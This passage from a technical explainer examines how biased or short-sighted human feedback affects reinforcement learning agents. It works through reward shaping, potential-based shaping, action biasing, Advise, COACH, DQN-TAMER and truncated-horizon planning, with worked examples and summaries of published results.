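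The researchers wrote three versions of the rules. The balanced version rewarded safe driving. The aggressive version rewarded lane changes and accelerating when a collision was possible. The reckless version penalised caution and rewarded abrupt manoeuvres that brought short-term gains, so it is the closest to Evaluator 1. In some runs, the program passed the scores through a learned model before adding them to the reward. In one of these runs, a language model checked the scores first.

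| Feedback | Average total reward per episode | Average steps before the episode ended |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 28.47 | 40 |
| Aggressive | 5.86 | 7 |
| Reckless | 1.84 | 3 |
| Aggressive, through a learned model | 29.43 | 40 |
| Reckless, through a learned model | 25.45 | 34.4 |
| Aggressive, corrected by a language model | 28.47 | 40 |

Aggressive feedback reduced the agent's reward by 79 per cent, and reckless feedback reduced it by 94 per cent. This was partly because the best agents earned only about 0.7 per step, while the rules could add or subtract several points. Under the aggressive rules, a car lost 2 points for staying in its lane and 2 more for keeping a safe distance from other vehicles, and could gain at most 2 for its speed. Under the reckless rules it could gain only 1. A crash ended these penalties. This is the reverse of the positive circuits problem, because an agent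 that expects mostly criticism gains from ending the episode early, even by failing.

The learned model protected the agent from most of the harm. Nazir and Banerjee attribute this to the model's ability to generalise, but they don't test that explanation separately.

The researchers corrected the scores with Mistral 7B, a small language model, without further training. The model received the data and score for each step and could replace scores it classified as biased. In one example, it changed the score for a step that ended in a collision from the rules' +4 to −1.5. The corrected feedback recovered the whole loss, but the researchers tested it only with the aggressive rules.

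The language model was also given the next state and whether the car had crashed, which a person judging in advance wouldn't know. It was therefore correcting bad judgments of known results, which is easier than correcting bad forecasts. The published comparisons include no agent that learned from the task reward alone, so we can't tell whether using the corrected feedback was any better than ignoring the feedback.

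The results were less clear in a second task, in which a robot arm had to reach a target. The average total reward was −38.2 with balanced feedback, −80.3 with aggressive feedback and −30.0 with reckless feedback. The paper counts the last figure as a 21 per cent loss, but rewards closer to zero are better here, so the reckless feedback beat the balanced feedback. When the language model corrected the feedback, the reward rose to −12.2, well above the level reached with the supposedly unbiased rules behind the balanced feedback. Those rules were evidently a poor guide to this task, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much harm bias does.

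### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add human judgements to the reward without changing which policy is best. The person scores states instead of actions. The score of a state, written Φ(s) (phi), is called its potential, and the agent receives the discounted change in score as an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the task is to balance a pole on a cart, for example, the score could be minus the pole's angle from upright. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. They also showed that any other kind of extra reward changes the best policy in some task, so this is the only safe kind if the designer knows nothing else about the environment.

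The first result follows from adding up the extra rewards along a path from s₀ to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The score of s₁ appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The two terms cancel. The same happens to every other state along the way, which leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a score of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount is the same for every path from s₀, so it can't change their ranking. In a task that never ends, γ^T shrinks towards zero, so the result is the same as long as the scores stay within fixed limits. The agent also can no longer gain extra reward by going around in loops, because it loses the credit for a state each time it leaves.

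Evaluator 2's scores show how this works when the person is badly wrong. He values A at 4.5, B at 3.6, C at 4 and D at 5, although D is worth only 1. The end of the episode has a score of 0.

| Action at A | True return | Shaped reward at the first step | Shaped reward from later steps, discounted | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 | none | −2.5 |
| Long | 3.24 | 0.9 × 3.6 − 4.5 = −1.26 | 0 | −1.26 |
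| Lure | 0.9 | 0.9 × 5 − 4.5 = 0 | 0.9 × (1 − 5) = −3.6 | −3.6 |

At the first step, "lure" looks best. But when the agent leaves D, it gets the true reward of 1 minus the 5 that Evaluator 2 predicted. Every return is exactly 4.5 lower than before, so "long" is still the best action. Evaluator 1's errors cancel in the same way. She values A and B at 2, C at 4 and D at 1, so her scores lower every return by 2.

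Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with the scores as its initial Q-values. This also explains why the errors don't last, since the person's opinion is only a first guess that experience overwrites.

The starting values can still save a lot of time. Suppose the agent starts with Evaluator 2's scores, uses a learning rate of 1 and takes the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. All three actions at A start at 4.5. One try of "short" lowers its estimate to 2, and one try of "long" lowers its estimate to 3.24, which is already correct because Evaluator 2 is right about B. "Lure" takes two tries, one to discover that D is worth 1 and another to update the estimate at A. The agent settles on "long" after four episodes, compared with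 about sixty without shaping.

Evaluator 1's pessimism helps less. All three actions start at 2, and the first try of "long" lowers its estimate to 1.8, so the agent goes back to "short". But that first try also corrects the estimate at B, so one more random try is enough. The agent waits about thirty episodes instead of sixty. Both evaluators speed up learning here, although they would have ruined the final policy under plain addition with a large enough weight.

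Badly wrong scores can also delay convergence and make the agent waste effort exploring, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). If "lure" led to a hundred rooms that Evaluator 2 overrated, the agent might have to visit all of them before giving up. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but an agent that runs out of training time may never find it.

The guarantee also depends on the score of the final state. If a person gave the end of "short" a score of 2 because it looked like a success, and left the other endings at 0, "short" would gain 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 that no later step would subtract. Its return would rise to 3.8 before subtracting the score of A, above the 3.24 for "long". Bahrpeyma notes that designers usually avoid this by fixing the score of every final state at zero.

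The program must also compute the extra reward with the task's own discount factor, even if the person who supplied the scores uses a different one. If the formula for F used Evaluator 1's factor of 0.5, the shaped return would be 0 for "short" and −1 for "long", so the final policy would reproduce her impatience.

### Advantages used as rewards

If people's feedback really is an advantage, as MacGlashan and colleagues proposed, adding it to the task reward could in principle be harmless. Written out for a single step, the advantage is

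A(s, a) = average of [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The advantage is the task reward with potential-based shaping, where the potential is the value V. An agent could add up accurate advantages as if they were rewards and still find the best policy. This holds even if V comes from a poor policy, as long as that policy stays fixed.

Evaluator 2 shows how accurate the feedback must be. If he rated every step by comparing what the agent got with what he had expected, his feedback would match the shaped rewards in the table. He would rate "lure" at 0, the highest of the three actions at A, and then correct for this by rating the exit from D at −4 when he saw the disappointing result. If he has stopped watching by then, or doesn't want to admit his mistake, "lure" keeps its total of 0 and the agent learns to prefer it.

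Evaluator 1 would never correct her mistake, however closely she watched. With her discount factor of 0.5, she rates "short" at 0, "long" at −1, and the steps through B and C at 0. Nothing that happens later surprises her, so she has no reason to rate the later steps higher to offset the −1.

Small errors that don't change the ranking of actions can also matter once an agent adds up advantages. Under the best policy, the best action in each state has an advantage of exactly 0, and every worse action has a negative one. Suppose a learned model gets the differences between actions right but adds 0.5 to every advantage. This doesn't affect an agent that takes the action with the highest predicted advantage, but it gives an agent that sums the predictions a reason to avoid finishing. In the version of the task with "wait" at B, waiting has a true advantage of −0.36, but the model predicts +0.14.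 Waiting forever is then worth 1.4, while going on through C is worth only 0.95. If the model subtracted 0.5 instead, the agent that sums predictions would have a reason to end the episode as soon as possible.

Preferences between clips of the same length don't reveal this kind of error. In the formula that Dandekar and colleagues use, adding the same amount to every step's advantage changes both clips' totals equally, so the predicted preference stays the same. A model can therefore predict people's choices perfectly and still be unsafe to use as a reward. This is a reason to use learned advantages directly for choosing actions, where only the differences between actions in the same state matter.

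### Turning advice about actions into potentials

Potential-based shaping needs a score for each state, but most human feedback is about actions. A trainer who disapproves of a left turn hasn't said how good the junction is. Researchers have extended the method to let the score depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The extra rewards still cancel along a path, but the amount that remains, −Φ(s, a), now differs between actions in the same state. An agent that simply chose the action with the highest learned Q-value could therefore choose wrongly. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) points out, the agent must remove the effect of the potentials from its Q-values to be sure of finding the best policy. It does this by adding Φ(s, a) back before it compares the actions.

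The theorem also covers scores that change during training, as when people change their minds, provided that the program uses the same score for a state when the agent arrives and when it leaves. Suppose Evaluator 2 sees the disappointing reward at D and immediately lowers his score from 5 to 1. If the program adds the old score on arrival but subtracts the new one on departure, the agent keeps most of the undeserved credit, and "Lure" appears to be worth 4.5 on that trip. The danger is greater for agents that store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma warns that recalculating only the arrival score in a stored step breaks the cancellation. Recalculating both scores from the current potential is sound at that moment, but the agent's target moves each time the scores change.

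In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and three co-authors proposed a way to turn any advice into a changing potential. Their program treats the advice as a reward with its sign reversed and learns the discounted sum of this reward while the agent is training. Once it has finished learning, the potential satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average. Moving the terms around gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a), so the extra reward is the advice itself. The potential starts at zero everywhere, and they argued that the agent could therefore choose actions by its learned Q-values without any correction.

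Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found a mistake in this argument. The current potential shifts the Q-values at each step, so the starting potential is the right correction only at the first step. In the three-action task, if the extra reward ends up equal to Evaluator 1's advice, the method is the same as plain addition with β at 1. The agent's return is then 3 for "short" and 2.24 for "long", so it chooses "short". Adding the current potential, which is −1 for "short" and +1 for "long", restores the true returns of 2 and 3.24.

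They confirmed the mistake in a grid of four cells, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a simulated adviser gave +1 for every move away from it. The discount factor was 0.3. The original method never settled on the best policy, even when the agent explored more. A simple explanation is that an agent can keep stepping away from the goal and back again, earning +1 on every other move. This gives a return of about 1.10, which is more than the 1 for finishing. Harutyunyan and her co-authors had tested only helpful advice, so this failure hadn't shown up in their experiments.

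The corrected method found the best policy despite the bad advice. But when Behboudian and colleagues switched to an adviser who rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The cause is a delay between the two uses of the potential. Constant praise for an action makes its potential more and more negative. When the agent chooses an action, the program adds back the latest, most negative value, but the rewards that the agent has already learned from reflect earlier, less negative values. The correction therefore subtracts more than the shaping added, which discourages the action that the adviser praised.

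Behboudian and colleagues wanted a method that could use any kind of advice, preserve the best policy and learn faster when the advice was good. The original method did not preserve the best policy, and the corrected version did not speed up learning. They left the task reward alone and let the advice influence only the agent's choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training. An earlier comparison by Knox and Stone also gave a reason to keep advice out of the reward, since adding feedback to the reward was the weakest of the four techniques they tested.

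## Using human feedback to choose actions, then letting it fade

When human feedback influences only which actions an agent takes, the agent still learns the value of each action, including those a person recommended by mistake, from the task reward alone. If the person's influence also fades over time, the agent ends up relying on what it has learned. Short-sighted advice can then slow learning without harming the final policy, provided the agent also tries the actions the person dislikes.

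### Four ways to use a human model

In 2010, Knox and Stone compared eight ways of combining a finished human model with an ordinary reinforcement learner. Two years later they looked more closely at the four most successful ones in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012):

| Technique | Rule | What the human model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βH(s, a) | The reward |
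| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βH(s, a) | Value updates and action choice |
| Action biasing | Choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βH(s, a) | Action choice |
| Control sharing | With probability β (at most 1), choose the action with the highest H(s, a); otherwise choose as usual | Action choice |

The weight β shrank by a fixed factor after each episode, except under Q augmentation.

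Suppose Evaluator 1 gives "short" +1 and "long" −1, and the agent already has accurate estimates of 2 for "short" and 3.24 for "long". Under action biasing with β at 1, the agent compares 2 + 1 = 3 with 3.24 − 1 = 2.24 and takes "short". The stored estimates don't change, because the agent updates them from the task reward alone. Once β falls below 0.62, the agent switches to "long" without relearning anything.

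Reward shaping has the same threshold, but it leaves errors in the estimates. With β at 2, the estimates settle at 4 for "short" and 1.24 for "long". As β fades, the estimate for "short" drops to 2 because the agent keeps taking that action, but the estimate for "long" stays at 1.24 until the agent happens to try it again.

Control sharing ignores the size of H, so Evaluator 1 either makes the decision or has no influence on it. If β starts at 1 and falls by 2 per cent per episode, she makes the choice at A about 50 times during training. The agent loses at most 1.24 each time, so it loses at most 62 in total.

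Q augmentation needs no fading. The agent adds βH to its estimates when it chooses actions and when it updates the estimates, so experience pushes the sum Q + βH towards the true return. The learned Q becomes 2 − β for "short" and 3.24 + β for "long", which cancels Evaluator 1's advice. Knox and Stone point out that the method is nearly equivalent to potential-based shaping with scores for actions.

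### Results in Mountain Car and cart pole

Knox and Stone tested the four techniques in Mountain Car and in cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The Mountain Car runs lasted 500 episodes and used models of two human trainers. In the 2010 study, one trainer's agent had ranked near the middle of a group of 19, and the other's had ranked first. The cart-pole runs lasted 150 episodes and used a model trained by one of the researchers.

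To succeed fully, a technique now had to pass four comparisons, beating both the ordinary learner and the human model on both total and final reward. The two action-only techniques, action biasing and control sharing, passed all four in both tasks. Q augmentation passed all four only in cart pole, and even there it did significantly worse than those two. Reward shaping beat the ordinary learner in Mountain Car but made no significant difference in cart pole, even at the best weight the researchers tried.

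A user who can't test many weights in advance also needs a technique that tolerates a poorly chosen one. Knox and Stone therefore varied β and compared how badly each technique did at its worst weight, how wide a range of weights helped, and whether the same weights worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, and neither was clearly better than the other. Techniques did better the more directly they affected the choice of actions and worse the more they interfered with value updates.

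The 2010 study also suggests that feedback can improve final performance as well as save time. When Knox and Stone gave the ordinary Mountain Car learner 1,000 episodes instead of 500, it still finished below most of the combinations that had beaten it. They also used their model of the trainer's feedback to score each state by the highest approval it predicted there, but this had less effect than any other technique. They suggest that trainers' feedback shows which action is better in a given state but contains little information about how good the state is.

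The experiments didn't deliberately use trainers with bad foresight, so they mainly show that action-only techniques make better use of reasonable feedback. The argument that these techniques can also recover from bad feedback depends on keeping that feedback out of the value estimates, and Knox and Stone's agents didn't keep it out completely. They learned with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates an estimate towards the value of the next action the agent actually takes. If a trainer misdirected such an agent at B, the mistake would lower its estimate for "long" at A. Q-learning avoids this by using the best available action in its updates. With SARSA, the distortion fades only as β shrinks and the agent revisits those states.

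### Why the agent must keep exploring

Fading removes the person's influence on future choices, but the agent must still learn about actions it hasn't tried. In the three-action task, suppose all estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 1, and the agent uses action biasing with Evaluator 1's advice. If β starts at 1 and loses 2 per cent per episode, it falls below 0.62 after 24 episodes. By then the agent may never have taken "long", in which case it still needs three trips to learn that "long" is worth 3.24.

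With one random action in ten, those trips take about 90 episodes on average. If the agent never acts at random, it chooses "short" forever. Evaluator 1's feedback then has no weight, but her mistake remains in the final policy because the agent never learned what "long" is worth.

Designers often reduce random exploration as training goes on, which can have almost the same effect. If the chance of a random action starts at one in ten and also shrinks by 2 per cent per episode, the agent will make only 1.67 random tries of "long" on average, however long it trains. It has about a 23 per cent chance of ever making the three trips it needs. The usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning does not apply here, because it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state.

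Initial estimates that are too high also encourage exploration, as Evaluator 2's scores did under potential-based shaping. If every estimate in the example started at 5, the agent would learn the true value of all three actions within six episodes, even with β at 1 and Evaluator 1 disapproving of "long". If β were much larger, her approval of "short" would outweigh the high initial estimates until β had faded.

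High starting values also interfere with good advice. In the 2010 study, Knox and Stone noticed that following the trainer's advice lowered the estimates for the recommended actions, while untried actions kept their unrealistically high ones. Nearly every combination with human feedback did best with low starting values, although the ordinary learner did best with high ones. A designer who chooses low starting values to get the most out of good advice therefore gives up some protection against bad advice.

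Even a sensible-sounding rule can hinder learning. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent in a simple environment without threats did significantly worse after it was advised to go up whenever it was on a ladder. In a block-stacking task, an agent that asked an expert for advice only where it was uncertain what to do learned better than an agent with no advice.

### Fading while the trainer is still there

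Shrinking the weight on human feedback after every episode works well when the trainer finishes giving feedback before the agent starts learning from the task reward. If the trainer can step in at any time, the weight must be able to rise again. It should rise only in situations the trainer has recently judged, because recent feedback about one part of a task doesn't justify trusting old feedback about another.

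For this purpose, Knox and Stone developed what they call an eligibility module. It describes the current state and action by a list of features f, each between 0 and 1, and stores a trace e for each feature that records how recently the trainer was active there. The weight is

β = c (e · f) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where e · f means multiplying each trace by its feature and adding up the results, and c is the largest weight allowed. If the features are 0.8 and 0.2, their traces are 1 and 0.25, and c is 2, then β is 2 × (0.8 + 0.05) = 1.7. During training, each trace rises by a fraction of its feature's value, up to a maximum of 1:

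eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + 0.2fᵢ)

A feature with a value of 1 reaches its maximum trace after five training steps. At every step without training, all the traces shrink by a fixed factor, so β returns to zero if the trainer stops training.

This protects the final policy from Evaluator 1 only if she eventually stops giving feedback. If she keeps returning to disapprove of "long", the weight on her feedback rises again each time, and the agent may keep taking "short" even though its own estimates are correct.

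Knox and Stone tested the module with action biasing and control sharing in both tasks. The trainer, one of the researchers, started either at the beginning or after 20 to 25 episodes of ordinary learning. All the combinations earned more than the ordinary learner. The smallest improvement came from control sharing in cart pole with a late start, which still earned almost twice as much. But each condition had only three runs, too few to test for statistical significance, and the trainer knew the task and the algorithm well.

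Another approach, which Knox and Stone credit to Mohan Sridharan, gives the human model more weight the more it agrees with the agent's own policy. This would favor Evaluator 1 early on, because after trying each action once, the agent also prefers "short" and her advice would look reliable. A far-sighted trainer would disagree with the agent and lose influence just when good advice could help most. That trainer would gain more weight than Evaluator 1 only once the agent had learned the value of "long" for itself.

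### Feedback as labels: Advise

Action biasing leaves the designer to guess how large the weight should be and how fast it should fade. Advise, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced, instead calculates the person's influence from the labels themselves. C is again the probability that a label is correct. If each state has only one right action, the probability that it is action a, judging by the labels alone, is proportional to

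π_F(a) ∝ C^Δₐ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

where Δₐ is "right" labels minus "wrong" ones for action a. The agent multiplies this by π_R(a), the probability that a is best according to its own experience of the task reward:

π(a) ∝ π_F(a) × π_R(a)

The product gives the probability of choosing each action. A few labels can guide an agent that has little experience, and strong evidence from the task reward can outweigh them, so there is no feedback weight to reduce over time.

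Multiplying the two policies gives only limited protection against Evaluator 1. With C at 0.8, her five "right" labels for "short" give it odds over "long" of 0.8⁵ to 0.2⁵, or 1,024 to 1. The agent would prefer "long" only if its own experience gave stronger evidence in the other direction. If she also labels "long" as wrong five times, the odds rise to about a million to one, and each further label like these multiplies them by four.

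Griffith and colleagues argue that an agent with enough labels should eventually choose the best policy with certainty, provided C isn't 0.5. They assume that the person knows the right answer and that only noise makes their labels wrong, which isn't true of Evaluator 1.

To test the effect of noisy feedback, the researchers had a simulated teacher label actions in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They varied how often the teacher gave feedback and how often it was right. The table shows the Pac-Man results over 300 episodes. A score of 0 means the agent earned as much as it would have without feedback, and the other scores give the difference as a share of the maximum possible reward.

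| Method | Every action labelled, all correct | Every action labelled, 55% correct | 10% labelled, all correct | 50% labelled, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | 0.58 | −0.33 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | −2.87 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | −0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Advise | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

When the labels were barely better than chance, Advise almost ignored them, while the other methods did harm. But Advise had an advantage, because the researchers gave it the true value of C. They had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout.

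In a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, but the three other methods barely differed from learning without feedback because the influence of the human feedback faded long before the agent had learned the game. A fading schedule that gives enough guidance on a short task can therefore be far too fast for a long one.

Simulated advice had to be more accurate to help in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019). Agents whose advice was right 80 per cent of the time did about as well as agents with no advice, and agents whose advice was right 95 per cent of the time did about as well as those whose advice was always right.

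### Estimating how reliable a person is

Since nobody knows the true C of a real person, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate it during training. They compare a trainer's labels with the agent's own experience. For one action in one state, the estimate is

C = (P₁h⁺ + P₀h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels. P₁ is the current probability that the action is best, and P₀ is the probability that it isn't. The program repeats the calculation because these probabilities themselves depend on C, and then averages the estimates over the states the agent visits.

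With eight simulated trainers whose true C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates converged to the true values. The agent learned faster than both an agent with no feedback and one that assumed C was 0.8 for every trainer. Even a trainer who was wrong four times in five was useful, because the agent learned to interpret each of that trainer's labels as its opposite.

This can correct some bias, since Evaluator 1's estimated C would fall if the agent's own experience kept contradicting her. Early on, however, the agent's estimates also favour "short", so she looks reliable. The method also gives each trainer a single C for the whole task. If she judged correctly in nine states out of ten and was wrong only where the reward is distant, her C would be about 0.9. Five wrong labels in the tenth state would then count for 59,049 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1, so her accuracy in the other states would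 give her mistakes more weight. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states but leave this to future work.

### Advise with human teachers

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested Advise with 26 volunteers. The volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes, then watched videos of the game and labelled actions as correct or bad. A Q-learning agent used these labels for 1,000 games, with C set to 0.7. The researchers compared the human teachers with a simulated teacher that labelled the same actions.

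| Teacher | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| Human | 462 | 413 |

The human teachers did better than the simulated one. They could recognise several ways to win, whereas the simulated teacher used only one winning strategy and gave negative feedback on other good moves.

The volunteers gave no label about 30 per cent of the time. Treating silence as approval improved the results, even when the researchers had told people that the agent would take silence to mean it could have done better. This may not hold elsewhere. The moves in the videos were better than random, so assuming that a move was good usually helped.

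The experiment provides little evidence about persistent errors in the final policy, because Q-learning always solved these boards in the end. The size of the rewards helps to explain why wrong labels couldn't do lasting harm. The agent chose actions with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/1.5) multiplied by the probability from the labels. With C at 0.7, an action with five "right" labels would be favoured by 69 to 1 over an action with five "wrong" ones. The second action would need a Q-value just over 6 points higher to cancel this, in a game where winning was worth 500. In the three-action task, "long" leads "short" by only 1.24, so the same labels in favour of "short" would outweigh that lead.

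Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Advise cannot represent this tendency because it treats each label as separate evidence.

### Changing the policy directly: COACH

COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on the advantage reading of feedback, changes the policy without estimating any values. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and f for the person's feedback, the change after each action is

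Δθ = αf × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π is the direction of change in θ that raises the action's probability fastest. Praise makes the action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three behaviours that didn't require combining earlier lessons. Neither algorithm used a task reward. Shah and colleagues later found that COACH could perform poorly because it left out the discount factor, which their own variant includes.

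If Evaluator 1's feedback matches the advantages she imagines, COACH learns to take "short". As the agent adopts it, her feedback for "short" shrinks to zero, since the action is no longer an improvement on its usual behaviour. Her feedback disappears because the agent now does what she wants, although this looks like fading. COACH has no independent estimate of how good "long" is to fall back on when she stops. MacGlashan and colleagues expected adding a task reward to be easy, but they didn't test this.

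### Two value functions and a fading weight

DQN-TAMER uses action biasing with neural networks. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, trained one network to estimate Q from the task reward and another to predict human feedback, H. The agent takes the action with the highest

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01 per cent at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. The agent still acts at random at least one time in ten, which gives it a chance to correct bad advice.

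The researchers tested DQN-TAMER with simulated feedback in an 8-by-8 maze and in a game where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. Some of the feedback arrived late or not at all, and in some tests it stopped after 30 episodes. Adding the feedback to the reward helped when it arrived immediately, but not when it was delayed. The agent that learned only from human feedback stopped improving when the feedback stopped. DQN-TAMER kept improving and did best in these tests.

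The simulated judge also had a kind of bad foresight, because it approved of every move that brought the agent closer to its target, measuring distance as if there were no walls. Where the only route led around a wall, it would always disapprove of the first step of the detour. DQN-TAMER's success in the maze is therefore some evidence that an agent can eventually overcome a systematic error in its feedback, although Arakawa and colleagues didn't analyse detours separately.

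They also let a small robot car learn from a person's facial expressions. The car learned to find its way through a maze even though the program misread about 15 per cent of the expressions. Because these errors came from the program, the demonstration shows that the car could learn from noisy signals but doesn't test the person's foresight.

### Reusing advice

Most of these methods are designed to get more out of limited human attention, and recent work does this by storing advice. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026), the agent remembers each recommended action and may repeat it in similar situations. The probability of reuse starts at 80 per cent and decays, much as in control sharing. A neural network estimates similarity from the last 16 states, and the agent reuses advice only if the stored recommendations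 for similar situations agree well enough.

This improved early learning, especially in complex tasks where the agent couldn't observe everything. But the advice came from trained programs that were right either always or 90 per cent of the time. The agreement check can filter out an occasional mistake. Evaluator 1's recommendations would pass it because they would be consistent with one another, and reusing them would then apply her mistake to situations she had never judged.

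### Advice with stated uncertainty

People can also say how sure they are of their guidance. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, tested this with an agent that had to cross a frozen lake of 12 by 12 tiles, a fifth of which were holes. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so the most it could earn in 10,000 episodes was 10,000.

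Before training, an adviser rated some of the tiles from −2 to +2. The program turned each rating into three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the tile is good, disbelief, and uncertainty (u). It then combined them with the agent's starting policy, which gave each of the four directions a probability of 25 per cent. For example, a rating of +2 for the goal raises the probability of stepping onto it from a neighbouring tile to about 35 per cent if u is 0.5, and to 57 per cent if u is 0. The agent then learned from the task reward and gradually overwrote the advice.

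The table shows the average total reward over 30 runs. One adviser was a program with complete knowledge of the lake, and the other was one of the researchers, who also knew the map. An agent without advice earned 698.

| Uncertainty u | Program, all tiles | Program, holes and goal (20%) | Human, 10% of tiles | Human, 5% of tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
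| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Advice on just 5 per cent of the tiles raised the reward more than tenfold when the uncertainty, u, was 0. All four kinds of advice helped significantly up to a u of 0.4. From 0.6 upwards, the differences from the unadvised agent were not statistically significant, although most of the averages were still well above 698, so results must have varied widely between runs.

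The researchers set the uncertainty themselves, and both advisers knew where the holes were. The table therefore shows the effect of giving less weight to well-informed advice, but not the effect of advice that is confident and wrong, which is more dangerous for long-term judgements. Under Dagenais and David's formulas, a rating of −2 with no uncertainty reduces the probability of stepping onto a tile to exactly zero. If the tile is safe and lies on the only route to the goal, an agent that follows this policy will never step on it and so never discover the mistake. With the uncertainty, u, at 0.2, it would still take that step about 8 per cent of the time.

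## Using human estimates in place of the distant future

Fading works because the agent eventually learns the distant consequences of its actions for itself. In some tasks it can't, because the reward is too far away or practice is too expensive. The designer can then have the agent learn from the task reward only a few steps ahead and use a human estimate for everything after that. This estimate, called a heuristic value and written h(s), is a guess of how good state s is in the long run.

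Researchers have proved how much harm a wrong estimate can do. Their theorems hold for any estimate, whether it comes from a person, a formula or an older program. Their experiments used no human estimates, so applying the theorems to people is an inference. It also requires people to assign numerical values to states, and Knox and Stone suspected that ordinary approval of actions contains little of that information.

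### Looking a few steps ahead

An agent that looks k steps ahead adds up the next k rewards and then the guess for the state it reaches:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k h(s_k)

With k at 1, the agent counts only the next reward and uses the evaluator's guess for everything after it, which researchers call acting greedily. In the three-action task, Evaluator 1 thinks B is worth 2, but its true value is 3.6. A greedy agent that uses her guess values "long" at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it takes "short", which gives 2. With k at 2, the agent looks as far as C, which she correctly values at 4, so "long" is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. Two steps are also enough to correct Evaluator 2's error, because the agent then counts the true reward of 1 for leaving D instead of his guess of 5.

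Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, proved general limits on the damage. If the guess is off by ε (epsilon), acting greedily can cost the agent a return on the order of

γε / (1 − γ)

Looking k steps ahead cuts the limit to the order of

γ^k ε / (1 − γ^k)

With γ at 0.95, the limits are as follows, leaving out a constant factor of 2 that appears in the proof:

| Steps ahead (k) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
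|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the lost return | 19ε | 9.3ε | 3.4ε | 1.5ε | 0.08ε |

The limit for a greedy agent is so high because the agent can repeat its mistake at every step. Sun and colleagues constructed a task with two rows of states to show that this can happen. Each step has a cost of 0 in the upper row and 1 in the lower row, and the agent can always choose which row to enter next. Suppose someone guesses that the future cost is about 0.5 everywhere, but slightly less in the lower row. The guess is off by about 0.5 in every state. With γ at 0.95, a greedy agent enters the lower row every time and has a total cost of 19, when it could have had a total of 0. An agent that looks two steps ahead counts the cost of the lower row and stays out of it.

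Most errors do far less harm than this. Evaluator 2's largest error is 4, so with γ at 0.9 the full limit on a greedy agent's loss is 2 × 0.9 × 4 / 0.1 = 72. The agent loses 3.24 − 0.9 = 2.34 by taking "lure", because it encounters his error only once per episode.

The proof of the k-step limit also assumes that a single policy gives the best k-step plan from every state, but such a policy may not exist. For an agent that makes a new plan after every step, the general guarantee is γ^k ε / (1 − γ), which is about 12ε for ten steps rather than 1.5ε. This guarantee still tightens as the agent plans further ahead, but more slowly.

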